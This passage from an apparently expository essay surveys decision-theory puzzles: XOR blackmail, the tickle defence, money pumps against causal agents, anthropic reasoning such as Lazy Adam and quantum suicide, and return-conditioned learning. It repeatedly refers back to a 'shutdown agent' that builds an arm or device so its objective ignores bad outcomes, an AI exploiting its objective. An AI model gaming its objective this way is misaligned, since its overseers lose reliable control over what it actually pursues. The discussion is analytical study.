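| Would pay | Gets the e-mail, loses $100 million | No e-mail, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Would refuse | No e-mail, loses nothing | Gets the e-mail, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

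The scandal is equally likely in both rows. Whether the agent is willing to pay changes only which cases include an e-mail. After reading the e-mail, the agent disregards the cases without one, which include every scandal if the agent is one that pays. The shutdown agent's arm sorted its bad outcomes into cases that its objective ignored. Here the researcher does the sorting, and the agent ignores the cases without an e-mail because it knows they didn't happen.

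If the researcher wrote to everybody, the e-mail would earn the researcher nothing, because paying would have an expected loss of $100.6 million and refusing one of $0.6 million. Selling the information honestly wouldn't bring in much either, because avoiding a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million is worth at most $0.6 million.

The trick also works only if the predictor is very accurate. If the researcher's errors are equally common for both kinds of agent and unrelated to the scandal, the evidential agent pays only when the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. At 99% accuracy, most e-mails to agents that refuse are mistakes, sent when there is no scandal. An agent that receives the e-mail then expects to lose about $43 million by refusing, which is less than the price.

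A less accurate predictor can succeed with a smaller demand. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a homeowner who hears a rumor of termites. An infestation would cost her $1 million, and the predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000. They call the case "XOR Blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the predictor writes only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. If termites are as unlikely as the scandal was, the predictor needs to be right only 60% of the time. The chance of termites is then about a third of a percentage point higher if she refuses than if she pays, which adds over $3,000 to her expected loss, more than the $1,000 demanded. Yudkowsky, in a note on the *termite dilemma*, objects to the word "blackmail" because the writer of the letter didn't cause the infestation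 and isn't threatening to cause one.

Abram Demski, commenting on Fallenstein's post, pointed out that an agent that knew of the plan beforehand would block the researcher's e-mails, because before any e-mail arrives, being an agent that pays is very bad news. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that evidential agents have reason to change themselves. A causal agent has a similar problem. Before Newcomb's predictor examines it, it would gladly pay for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box.

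An agent can refuse the letter's demand for payment and still take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Under functional decision theory, an agent should consider what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017). Levinstein and Soares argue that an accurate prediction depends on that output but the presence of termites does not, so the agent takes one box and refuses to pay. They admit that the theory still lacks a full account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output.

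### Paying to spoil a signal

Isaacs and Levinstein give an example without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. He then forgets the round. He is sure he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

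When John sees red, the chance of tails is 90% if he is someone who doesn't pay. If he is someone who pays, he may already have rigged the light, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In that case, his chance of torture is about 87% if every red flash counts equally. Paying is therefore evidence that he is less likely to be tortured, even though it only makes the light less informative.

The result depends on how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the chance of tails is about 84% whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar.

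### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that Susan already has the evidence that smoking would give her. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and she can feel that desire, or "tickle". If 80% of people with the desire have the lesion, then once Susan notices the desire, her chance of having the lesion is 80%, and smoking doesn't raise it.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument, which comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If a common cause can affect the act only through T, then

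P(a | T, cause) = P(a | T, no cause)

and it follows that P(cause | T, a) = P(cause | T). An agent that knows T learns nothing more about the cause from its act. Fallenstein found the smoking lesion unconvincing for this reason, since an AI system would know its own utility function, and devised the e-mail as a stronger case.

Neal objects that the lesion might influence people's decision rule instead of their desires. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows the statistics, but the lesion inclines people toward causal decision theory. Then Susan's desires don't distinguish her from people without the lesion, and her decision to smoke is itself evidence that she has it. Ahmed thinks this is absurd, because a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them causal and evidential decision theory agree. Eells argues that a common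 cause wouldn't change which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of the correlation, and that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so some of them must be using the wrong rule.

Agents may also not know T. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has them discover it by deliberating: as they lean toward one act, their beliefs about what they will do shift. Khan reports that this works in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential agent ends up taking both boxes. Yudkowsky notes the same consequence, which is unwelcome to anyone who likes evidential decision theory because it takes only one box. The method works less well in "Death in Damascus", where Death waits for a traveler in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever he predicts she will choose, and she dies if they meet. As soon as she leans toward one city, the other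 looks safer. Khan shows that the result depends on how her beliefs about the two cities change as she deliberates, and that under one plausible assumption the method gives no firm answer.

When an act is perfectly correlated with some fact, it remains evidence for that fact however well the agent knows its own desires. In a case from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it lacks the lesion and won't. Smoking would therefore imply that it has the lesion.

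Demski applied the defence to Fallenstein's e-mail. If the agent already knows that it will pay, the researcher's prediction is settled, and refusing might seem to save $100 million with no downside. But when the agent considers refusing, it probably considers a world in which the researcher predicted the refusal and there is a scandal. Demski also describes an agent with a rule that if it ever proves what it will do, it does something else. This agent can't know its choice in advance but still trusts the researcher's prediction, so it pays.

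Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose a poor act, and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on choosing the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset, so the poor act may look better.

### Leaving out the signal behind an act

An evidential agent must condition on everything it knows as well as on its act. If it leaves out the signal that prompted the act, its calculation can include a correlation that it has no reason to believe in.

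The farmer with the barometer wants rain, which follows 82% of low readings and 18% of high ones. Suppose the farmer covers the hay on mornings with a low reading and, apart from rare slips, leaves it uncovered on the others. In the farm's records, it rains on about 82% of the days with covered hay and 18% of the rest. If the barometer reads high today and the farmer forgets to take the reading into account, covering the hay seems to make rain more than four times as likely. Once the farmer takes it into account, the chance of rain is 18% whether or not the hay is covered.

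Neal finds the same mistake in a story meant to mock people who take both of Newcomb's boxes. The predictor on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque one empty. But she could see that her fellow students favored taking both boxes, so before choosing she could infer that the opaque box was empty. Given everything she knew, taking only that box would not have been evidence that it held a million dollars, so taking both was also the right choice under evidential decision theory.

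This doesn't help the agent with the e-mail. If it ignored the e-mail, it would put the chance of a scandal at 0.4% whether it paid or refused, and it would refuse. Paying is linked to good news only when the agent takes the e-mail into account. Its beliefs are correct, so more careful conditioning can't remove the link.

### Conditioning on acts or on policies

Everitt and colleagues define two versions of evidential decision theory for agents that face several choices in sequence. The action-evidential agent updates its beliefs on the act it is about to take. The policy-evidential agent also updates on everything it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

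They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant but is evidence of infection, so both evidential agents refuse to pet one. Suppose the agent might meet a kitten later, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent makes no such inference until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

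Conditioning on policies seems to bring the infinite improbability drive back. Suppose rain is as likely as not, and the agent believes that it has a 1% chance of standing on its head tomorrow and a 99% chance of going to work, whatever the weather. It considers the policy "stand on my head if it rains, and go to work if it doesn't". Conditional on the agent following this policy, the probability of rain is

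(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

The agent appears to have nearly eliminated the chance of rain by planning to act out of character if it rains. Everitt and colleagues ruled out most policies of this kind, because their agents may adopt only plans that they would still want to carry out when the time came. If it does rain, standing on its head is pointless, so the agent goes to work. A machine that forced the agent onto its head wouldn't help either, because a headstand in the rain would no longer be surprising, and planning one would therefore not be evidence against rain.

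The policy-evidential agent still pays the researcher because of the same requirement, that its policy be best after every history. After the e-mail only one choice remains, so conditioning on the policy is the same as conditioning on the act. To refuse, an agent must compare policies as it would have before the e-mail and then stick to the result. Under that comparison refusing is better, with a loss of $0.6 million instead of $100.2 million.

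Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent makes the same predictions about its next observation whether it intervenes on its next act or on its whole policy. Interventions give no evidence about hidden facts, so future interventions can't change the agent's present beliefs.

Evidential agents of both kinds will also avoid information. They decline to look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was in it. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version in which the agent pays $1 to stop the experimenters from telling it what the box contains. They consider this more defensible than John's payment, since ignorance at least changes what the agent will do later.

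### Letting a coin choose the act

Coupling uses chance to make an event carry new information, whereas randomising an act stops it from carrying information about its usual causes. If Susan decides whether to smoke by flipping a fair coin, the lesion can't affect how the coin lands, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

The decision to use a coin may still be evidence. Neal imagines a Newcomb's problem in which half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the opaque box is full, whatever the outcome of the random draw. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the box, because her choice of odds has already revealed what is in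 it. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first discussed Newcomb's problem in print, avoided such complications by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

A coin can also defeat a predictor. Levinstein and Soares take an example from Ahmed in which the traveler values her life at $1,000 and can go to either city for free. Death predicts her perfectly unless she pays $1 for a coin whose result he can't foresee. She is sure to die without the coin but survives half the time with it, so an evidential agent expects a net gain of $499 and buys it.

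A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed, so it doesn't pay the dollar to use the coin, and it dies. If it thinks Death is equally likely to be in Damascus or Aleppo, going to either city is worth $500 and using the coin is worth $499. If it thinks one city is more likely, going to the other is worth more than $500.

### What predictors can take from a causal agent

Under causal decision theory, the agent should refuse the demand in the researcher's e-mail. Intervening on the payment doesn't change the probability of a scandal, so paying only costs the agent $100 million. If the agent knows that it refuses such demands, it can infer from the e-mail that there is a scandal, but it still has no reason to pay.

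Other schemes exploit causal agents. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore contains money only a quarter of the time, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses an average of $0.25. An evidential agent buys nothing because it recognizes this expected loss.

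The causal agent reasons that the contents of the boxes are fixed. Since the seller predicted at most one purchase, at least one box contains $3. The agent's probabilities that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

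Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, the seller offers to cancel it for $0.20. The causal agent foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, although it could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are right only 51% of the time. If she puts $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, the causal agent will still buy one, and she will make about a cent on average. A buyer who tossed an unpredictable coin would make money on average in the original game, but a causal agent never strictly prefers to toss one. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin.

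Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to change the theory. An agent that followed the plan it would have chosen at the start would refuse the $0.20 deal, but would still buy a box when that was its only decision. An agent that kept several probability estimates and judged each option by the worst of them would buy nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This change seems to have the fewest drawbacks, though the agent would no longer have a single set of probabilities.

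Soares and Fallenstein add a case of real blackmail. A cautious researcher has a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day, and releases it only against agents that are almost sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying prevents the damage, so a causal agent pays, which makes it a target. An evidential agent that had already seen the virus would pay too. The researcher would leave alone only an agent that could hold to an earlier plan of refusing.

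### Should counterfactual and conditional expectations agree?

Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent's expectation of what would happen if it acted should equal its expectation conditional on acting. If the two differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

For example, suppose an agent gives some event a 90% chance conditional on doing A, but only a 50% chance under the intervention do(A). Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 88 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, with a refund if the agent doesn't do A. The agent still treats its later act as an ordinary uncertain event, so it values the ticket at 90 cents and buys it. When the time comes to do A, the agent switches to the causal estimate and values the ticket at 50 cents, so it sells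 the ticket back for 52 cents. It has lost 36 cents whether or not the event happens.

Demski doesn't conclude that agents should simply condition on their acts, because of a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses only because its logic is inconsistent. The agent can then reason as follows:

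1. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to −10. I would then stay put.
2. If I crossed despite that proof, my logic would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
3. So if I can prove that crossing is bad, crossing is bad.

By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and never crosses, although a consistent agent could cross safely.

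As a way out, Demski proposes calculating the two expectations separately, so that they agree in real situations but can differ inside a supposition. While the agent supposes that it has a proof against crossing, it can still expect 10 from crossing. It would then cross even in the imagined case, so the proof fails at its first step. Demski hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, also constructs a Dutch book against agents that treat their acts as evidence. It uses a variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a person wakes without knowing whether she has woken before, and it relies on her present act being evidence about what she does on other occasions. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a Dutch book to argue against causal decision theory, but they advise caution about judging any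 theory by decisions spread over time. Isaacs and Levinstein would reject Demski's conclusion more directly, because John pays to rig the light precisely because he uses conditional expectations. Demski's proposal also leaves out problems in which an agent does best by following a plan it would have made before seeing the evidence, such as refusing the researcher's e-mail.

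## Conditioning on one's own existence

An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence. Some philosophers argue that people should also treat their own existence, and their position among everyone who ever lives, as evidence. An agent that can influence how many people there will be can use this reasoning to make an unlikely event seem almost certain.

### A random member of all observers

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers who ever exist. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) explains that you first give each possible world the probability that an outsider would give it. Within each world, you then treat yourself as equally likely to be any member of your "reference class", the group of observers you compare yourself with.

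Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* gives an example where the assumption works well. A hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, and each has to guess the outside color of his own cell. Ninety of the cells are blue and 10 are red. If all the prisoners follow the assumption and guess blue, 90 of them are right.

The assumption also leads to the doomsday argument. In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, Aaronson supposes that about 80 billion people have lived so far, and that humanity will either die out soon or grow to a total of 80 quadrillion. If humanity reaches the larger total, the chance of being among the first 80 billion is one in a million. So if the two futures seemed equally likely at first, early extinction now seems a million times more likely. Unlike Bostrom's characters, nobody in this argument chooses how large the population will be.

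### Lazy Adam and the deer

Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child, by a method that can't fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Adam then puts his feet up and waits. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. On an ordinary morning, the chance of a wounded deer is 1 in 10,000.
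2. If the deer comes, there will be no child. Adam and Eve will be the only people ever, so the probability of being among the first two is 1.
3. If no deer comes, more than two billion people will live, and the probability of being among the first two is less than one in a billion.
4. Adam knows that he is among the first two. The odds in favor of the deer are therefore at least 0.0001 × 1 to 0.9999 × 0.000000001, or about 100,000 to 1.

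If Adam makes no such resolution, the size of his family doesn't depend on the deer, and its chance stays at 1 in 10,000. He can also repeat the trick, but ten deer on ten mornings have a prior probability of 1 in 10^40, so he would have to plan for something like 10^40 descendants.

Bostrom gives three more cases. In the card trick, Adam shuffles a deck, and Eve later decides that she wants the top card to be the queen of spades. They resolve to have a child unless the top card is that queen. The shuffle is already over, so Eve seems to be changing the past.

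In UN++, an all-powerful world government in 2100 faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. For each burst that happens, the government will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a large factor.

Quantum Joe is alone in the universe. He builds a device that outputs a random digit and a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is zero. A zero destroys the machine, and he is the only observer who ever exists.

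The same calculation gives these odds, with a factor of 1,000 for UN++:

| | Desired outcome | Chance for an outsider | Odds for the person reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lazy Adam | A deer comes | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Card trick | Queen of spades on top | 1 in 52 | 20 million to 1 |
| UN++ | A given burst fails | 1 in 10 | 111 to 1 |
| Quantum Joe | The digit is zero | 1 in 10 | 1,100 to 1 |

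Adam's case has all three ingredients of the exploit. He conditions on being one of the first two people, ties the size of the population to the deer, and divides by the probability of being one of the first two, which his resolution has reduced to about 1 in 10,000. The lottery agent's device removed losing tickets from its average, and Adam's descendants nearly remove mornings without a deer from his, leaving those mornings with less than a billionth of their weight.

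But unlike the shutdown agent, Adam doesn't need an unusual objective. He may want only breakfast, and his beliefs are distorted instead. He also still exists, hungry, on every morning without a deer, and he gives those mornings less weight only because so many other people come after them.

### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom denies that the self-sampling assumption gives Adam power over deer. An outsider who isn't in the reference class, and who knows everything Adam knows except facts such as "I am Adam", would put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000, even after learning of the resolution. The calculation therefore shows that Adam has reason to expect a deer, not that one will come. If 10,000 separate Adams tried the plan, about 9,999 of them would get no deer.

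Bostrom uses David Lewis's method to work out whether a deer would have come if Adam, supposing he really lived and never tried the plan, had tried it. Among the possible worlds where Adam tries the plan, the method picks the one most like the actual world, both in its laws of nature and in its history up to the resolution. In that world, the deer are wherever they really were that morning, and no law connects them with Adam's family planning. So no deer would have come if he had tried.

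Adam's resolution still changes what he should expect, but Bostrom points out that it is only evidence of the outcome, as a falling barometer is only evidence of a storm. Adam is giving himself reason to expect the outcome he wants without causing it.

Adam can follow this argument, but it doesn't help him. We know his plan would have failed because we know many people were born after him, but Adam doesn't know whether anyone will be. If he knew he would have descendants, he would expect no deer to come after he made his resolution, since he will have descendants only if none comes.

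Bostrom argues that misleading Adam badly does not show the self-sampling assumption is wrong, because probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual positions, such as the ten prisoners in red cells. This argument is less convincing for Adam than for the prisoners. There are a hundred prisoners whatever they guess, but the number of people who could benefit from the self-sampling assumption depends on whether the deer comes. Bostrom acknowledges this complication.

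UN++ is harder to dismiss, because people could conceivably set up such a government, and they would then have strong reason to expect the gamma-ray bursts not to happen. Bostrom argues that this doesn't show people already have the power to prevent the bursts, because if nobody ever adopts the plan, it is false that adopting it would have prevented them. Anyone who accepts the self-sampling assumption should also think it astronomically unlikely that the plan will ever go ahead, since that would require either a string of remarkable coincidences or an absurdly early place in human history, and both are very improbable.

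Whether UN++ should adopt the plan depends on its decision theory. Non-causal theories recommend the plan if the bursts are harmful enough, because adopting it is evidence that they won't happen. Causal decision theory normally rejects it, because colonies have no effect on distant stars. Bostrom adds that if a long enough run of coincidences counts as causation, UN++ has reason to make whichever choice it expects to make.

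### The odd beliefs that remain

Bostrom still finds some of the results deeply counterintuitive. One is Adam's confidence in the deer. Another comes from a story in which a serpent tells Eve not to worry about pregnancy. The ordinary risk is about one half, but a child would make her one of the first two people among billions, so she should put the risk at less than one in a billion. (The philosopher John Leslie objects that the reasoning works only if the future is already settled. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can in any case ask what Eve should believe in a deterministic world.)

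The third is Quantum Joe's belief that a zero is almost certain, although he knows its physical chance is 10%. Under Lewis's "Principal Principle", a person's confidence in an event should match its known objective chance, unless the person has certain kinds of extra information. Bostrom counts Joe's knowledge of his own position among observers as such information. On this view Joe is consistent, but his confidence is just as strange.

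In practice, Adam could hardly be sure that he was among the first two people, or that he would carry out his resolution. Bostrom replies that more realistic assumptions would shrink the shifts in probability but not remove them.

Bostrom's remedy, in *Observation Selection Theory*, lets the reference class depend on what a person knows. It divides each life into short "observer-moments" and compares each moment only with similar ones. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. On heads it creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails only one with a black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, when they can see their own beards.

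If the reference class contains every moment, the moments of seeing a black beard are a quarter of the total on heads and half on tails, so somebody who sees a black beard should think tails twice as likely as heads. If these moments form their own class, they make up all of it on either result, and the odds stay even. Similarly, Adam could compare himself only with people who know they are among the first two. Everyone in that class is among the first two whether or not the deer comes, so the chance that it comes stays at 1 in 10,000.

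The reference class can't be too narrow, however. Suppose one theory implies that nearly all observers measure the physical constants we measure, and another implies that only a few deluded observers do. Our measurements ought to favor the first theory. But if the universe is large enough, both theories imply that somebody sees exactly what we see. If we compared ourselves only with observers whose experiences we couldn't tell from our own, our measurements would favor neither theory. Bostrom therefore leaves the choice of class partly open, and anyone willing to accept Adam's conclusion may still use the class of all observers.

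The rival self-indication assumption also removes Adam's confidence. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all *possible* observers, so worlds with more people get more weight. This exactly offsets the lower chance of being Adam in a crowded world. But Armstrong describes how the assumption makes a "presumptuous philosopher" nearly certain that we live in the larger of two possible universes, before physicists have done the experiment that would decide between them.

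In Armstrong's own approach, anthropic decision theory, the agent keeps the probabilities an outsider would assign, works out which other agents will decide as it does, and chooses what is best by its own values given that their decisions are linked. This doesn't require deciding what Adam should believe.

Take a woman who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the other awakening. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of x, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on each of two occasions on tails. If she cares about her total gain, she expects

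½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and pays up to £2/3. If she cares about her average gain per awakening, she pays only up to £1/2. She seems to hold different beliefs about the coin in the two cases, but only her values differ.

Armstrong leaves Adam and Eve to later work, but the theory is easy to apply to their case. Adam's descendants don't face his choice, so he can coordinate only with Eve, and he uses the ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000. If he cares only about himself and Eve, the plan is bad.

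An Adam who wants to maximise the average happiness of everyone who ever lives might still adopt the plan. If his descendants are as happy as he normally is, one hungry morning for two people makes almost no difference to an average over billions. UN++ could likewise dilute the suffering from a burst by creating contented people. This is still a kind of coupling, because the agent adds people to the average only when things go badly, but the agent no longer expects anything strange to happen. An agent that cares about total happiness has no such incentive.

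### Guess a solution or die

An agent could also arrange not to exist in the bad cases. Aaronson recalls a "surefire" way to win the lottery, in which a player buys a ticket and kills themselves if it loses. Any player still alive to ask about the result must have won. The shutdown agent with the lottery ticket follows the same plan, with shutdown in place of death.

*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, also by Aaronson, turns this into a method of computing. The problem is to find a setting of n yes-or-no variables that makes a logical formula true. Each setting is quick to check, but there are 2^n of them, and no known method always finds a correct one quickly. In Aaronson's algorithm, a person guesses a setting at random, checks it, and kills themselves if it is wrong, so everyone who survives has a solution.

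If the formula has no solution, nobody survives to report this. Aaronson's fix is to do nothing with probability 2^−2n, where n is the number of variables. With 20 variables, there are about a million settings, so if exactly one works, the chance of guessing it is about one in a million, while the chance of doing nothing is about one in a trillion. A survivor who did nothing can therefore be confident that there was no solution, since otherwise survivors who guessed a solution would outnumber those who did nothing by about a million to one.

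An onlooker finds a dead guesser in all but about one run in a million. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so some branch contains a living guesser, but the onlooker is still very unlikely to see one. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), an April Fools' paper with sound logic, describes a version that removes this disagreement between guesser and onlooker by killing every observer in the universe after a wrong guess. The method avoids a long running time but causes many more deaths.

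The weapon has to be extremely reliable, like the shutdown agent's device. If it misfires once in a thousand attempts, survivors with a wrong answer outnumber those with the right one by about a thousand to one.

Aaronson gives two reasons not to reason this way. First, most people don't accept conditioning on their own survival when making decisions. Doing so would let you justify jumping off a building by considering only the cases in which there happened to be a trampoline below. Second, Aaronson suggests that the difficulty of such search problems may be a physical principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. If it is, no valid form of reasoning can allow arbitrary conditioning on one's own existence.

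This second argument assumes that guess-and-die would count as solving the problem. Aaronson states the principle for a procedure that gives you an answer with probability at least two thirds. Guess-and-die passes that test only if we already ignore the cases in which the guesser dies.

### What postselection adds to a computer

Computer scientists study a version of this filter in which nobody dies. In postselection, they discard every run of a computation in which a chosen event doesn't happen. *Classical simulation of commuting quantum computations implies collapse of the polynomial hierarchy* (2010) treats postselection as a theoretical tool, because doing it in practice may take exponentially long. Finding the one solution among a million settings by discarding failures takes about a million attempts.

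If discarded runs didn't count toward the running time, an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A quantum computer could do even more. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, proves that it could solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether *most* settings of a formula's variables make it true, which depends on how many solutions there are and not just on whether one exists.

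The proof uses the fact that quantum amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. Let s be the number of settings that make the formula true. By postselecting, the computer can prepare a quantum bit with one amplitude proportional to s and the other to 2^n − 2s. The second amplitude is positive if fewer than half of the settings work and negative if more than half do. One amplitude may be far too small to detect, so the computer tries a range of scale factors, postselecting each time. Some factor makes both amplitudes positive and nearly equal exactly when fewer than half of the settings work, and the computer can detect this by repeated measurements.

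Ordinary computers with postselection probably can't match this. According to *Computation in generalised probabilistic theories* (2014), if they could, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes, would collapse to its third level, which is thought unlikely.

Aaronson also combines guess-and-die with the story of Adam and Eve, so that nobody has to die. The couple guess a setting of the n variables at random and plan to have no children if it is correct, and about 2^(2n) descendants if it is wrong. With 20 variables and one solution, the self-sampling assumption gives them odds of about 500,000 to 1 that their guess is right. An onlooker would almost always see them guess wrong and start a family of about a trillion.

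### The lottery winner who makes copies

An agent could also try to multiply its experiences of good outcomes instead of removing bad ones. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who runs as a computer program and buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The draw is a quantum event, so every ticket wins in some branch. The program pauses before the draw. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds so they can see that they have won, then pauses them and merges them into one.

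If every copy's experience counts equally, the winning branch has a weight of one trillion divided by one billion, or 1,000, against about 1 for all the losing branches combined. The player should therefore be 99.9% confident of waking up as a winner. After the copies merge, the one remaining program remembers winning, so the player should apparently expect to remain a winner too. An onlooker still has only a one in a billion chance of seeing the ticket win.

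The player makes the number of experiences depend on the draw, and calculates probabilities by dividing by the total number of experiences. It adds copies to the outcome it wants because it might wake up as any of them, whereas Adam added people to the outcome he wanted to avoid because he knew he wasn't one of them.

Yudkowsky finds no satisfying solution. One option is to accept that a person can gain private psychic powers by copying themselves. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the player should expect to be a winner five seconds after the draw but a loser after fifteen. But a player who is a winner at five seconds will almost certainly still be one at fifteen, so by the usual rules of probability, the chance of being a winner at fifteen seconds should also be about 99.9%.

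A more radical answer is that no later person is "you", so the player has nothing to expect. Yudkowsky resists this because a selfish person would then have no reason not to jump off a cliff. Another answer is that identical copies add no experience. The player could then make the copies differ by showing each one a slightly different scene, and have them forget the difference before the merger.

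Quantum branching doesn't have this problem. When a quantum event splits one branch into a trillion, the new branches share the original's weight, and merging them only restores that weight. Yudkowsky doesn't see how to set up a similar rule for programs, since anyone with more processors can run more copies.

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tests the player's expectations by asking which trades a person would accept beforehand. Giving up a chocolate bar now so that a single copy gets two bars after a win is clearly a bad trade. If every winning copy gets two bars, whether the trade is worth making depends on the player's values, as it did for the woman with the coupon. A player who adds up the copies' enjoyment values the offer at 2,000 bars and one who averages it at two billionths of a bar, but neither has to expect to win.

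A commenter on Yudkowsky's post likewise favored a decision theory that doesn't use what a person expects to experience. But people's preferences are often about what they will experience. Someone who will be tortured in an hour might wonder whether to make many copies of themselves who won't be tortured, to make the torture seem less likely. The commenter had no answer to this problem, and twelve years later knew of no significant progress on it.

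## Learned policies that condition on a good outcome

In Aaronson's guess-and-die algorithm, survivors can trust their answer only because everyone who guessed wrong has died. Some machine-learning methods similarly select the past runs that ended well and copy what the agent did in them, even if the good outcome was only luck.

### Asking a model for a high return

The return of a run is the total reward collected during it. In return-conditioned learning, developers train a model on recorded runs to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. They then give the model a new situation and a high return, and carry out the action it predicts. The best-known version, the decision transformer (Chen et al., 2021), uses the same kind of neural network as language models.

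If training goes perfectly, a model in situation s that is asked for a return of z chooses act a with probability

P(a | s, return = z) = P(a | s) × P(return = z | s, a) / P(return = z | s)

The first factor, P(a | s), is how often the recorded agents chose a.

Suppose a safe act always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. Out of 20,000 recorded runs, half took the safe act and half gambled:

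| | Returned 10 | Returned 5 | Returned 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe act | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Gamble | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |

If someone asks the model for 10, only the 100 winning gambles match the request, so the model gambles every time. It averages 0.1, although the safe act would have earned 5 and the recorded agents averaged 2.55. More data wouldn't help, because the model's prediction is already correct: every agent that got 10 had gambled. The model would do well if asked for 5, but the person asking would have to know that 5 is the right number to request.

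### How this differs from building the arm

The model ignores losing gambles, just as the shutdown agent ignored losing lottery tickets. But the model didn't create the link between gambling and a return of 10, which was already in the records. It acts as if the winners got that return through skill rather than luck.

The two calculations also have different denominators. The shutdown agent's denominator depends on its own act, whereas the return-conditioned model divides by P(return = z | s), which is the same for every act.

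Suppose half the recorded agents watched the coin and half built the arm, and somebody deleted every run that ended in a shutdown. In both groups, 45% of the original runs had heads and an unpressed button, so a model asked for a return of 10 is equally likely to watch or build. A model trained on the same records to predict each act's average return would choose the exploit and build the arm, because the surviving runs average 10 with the arm and 5 without it.

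### The experiments of 2022

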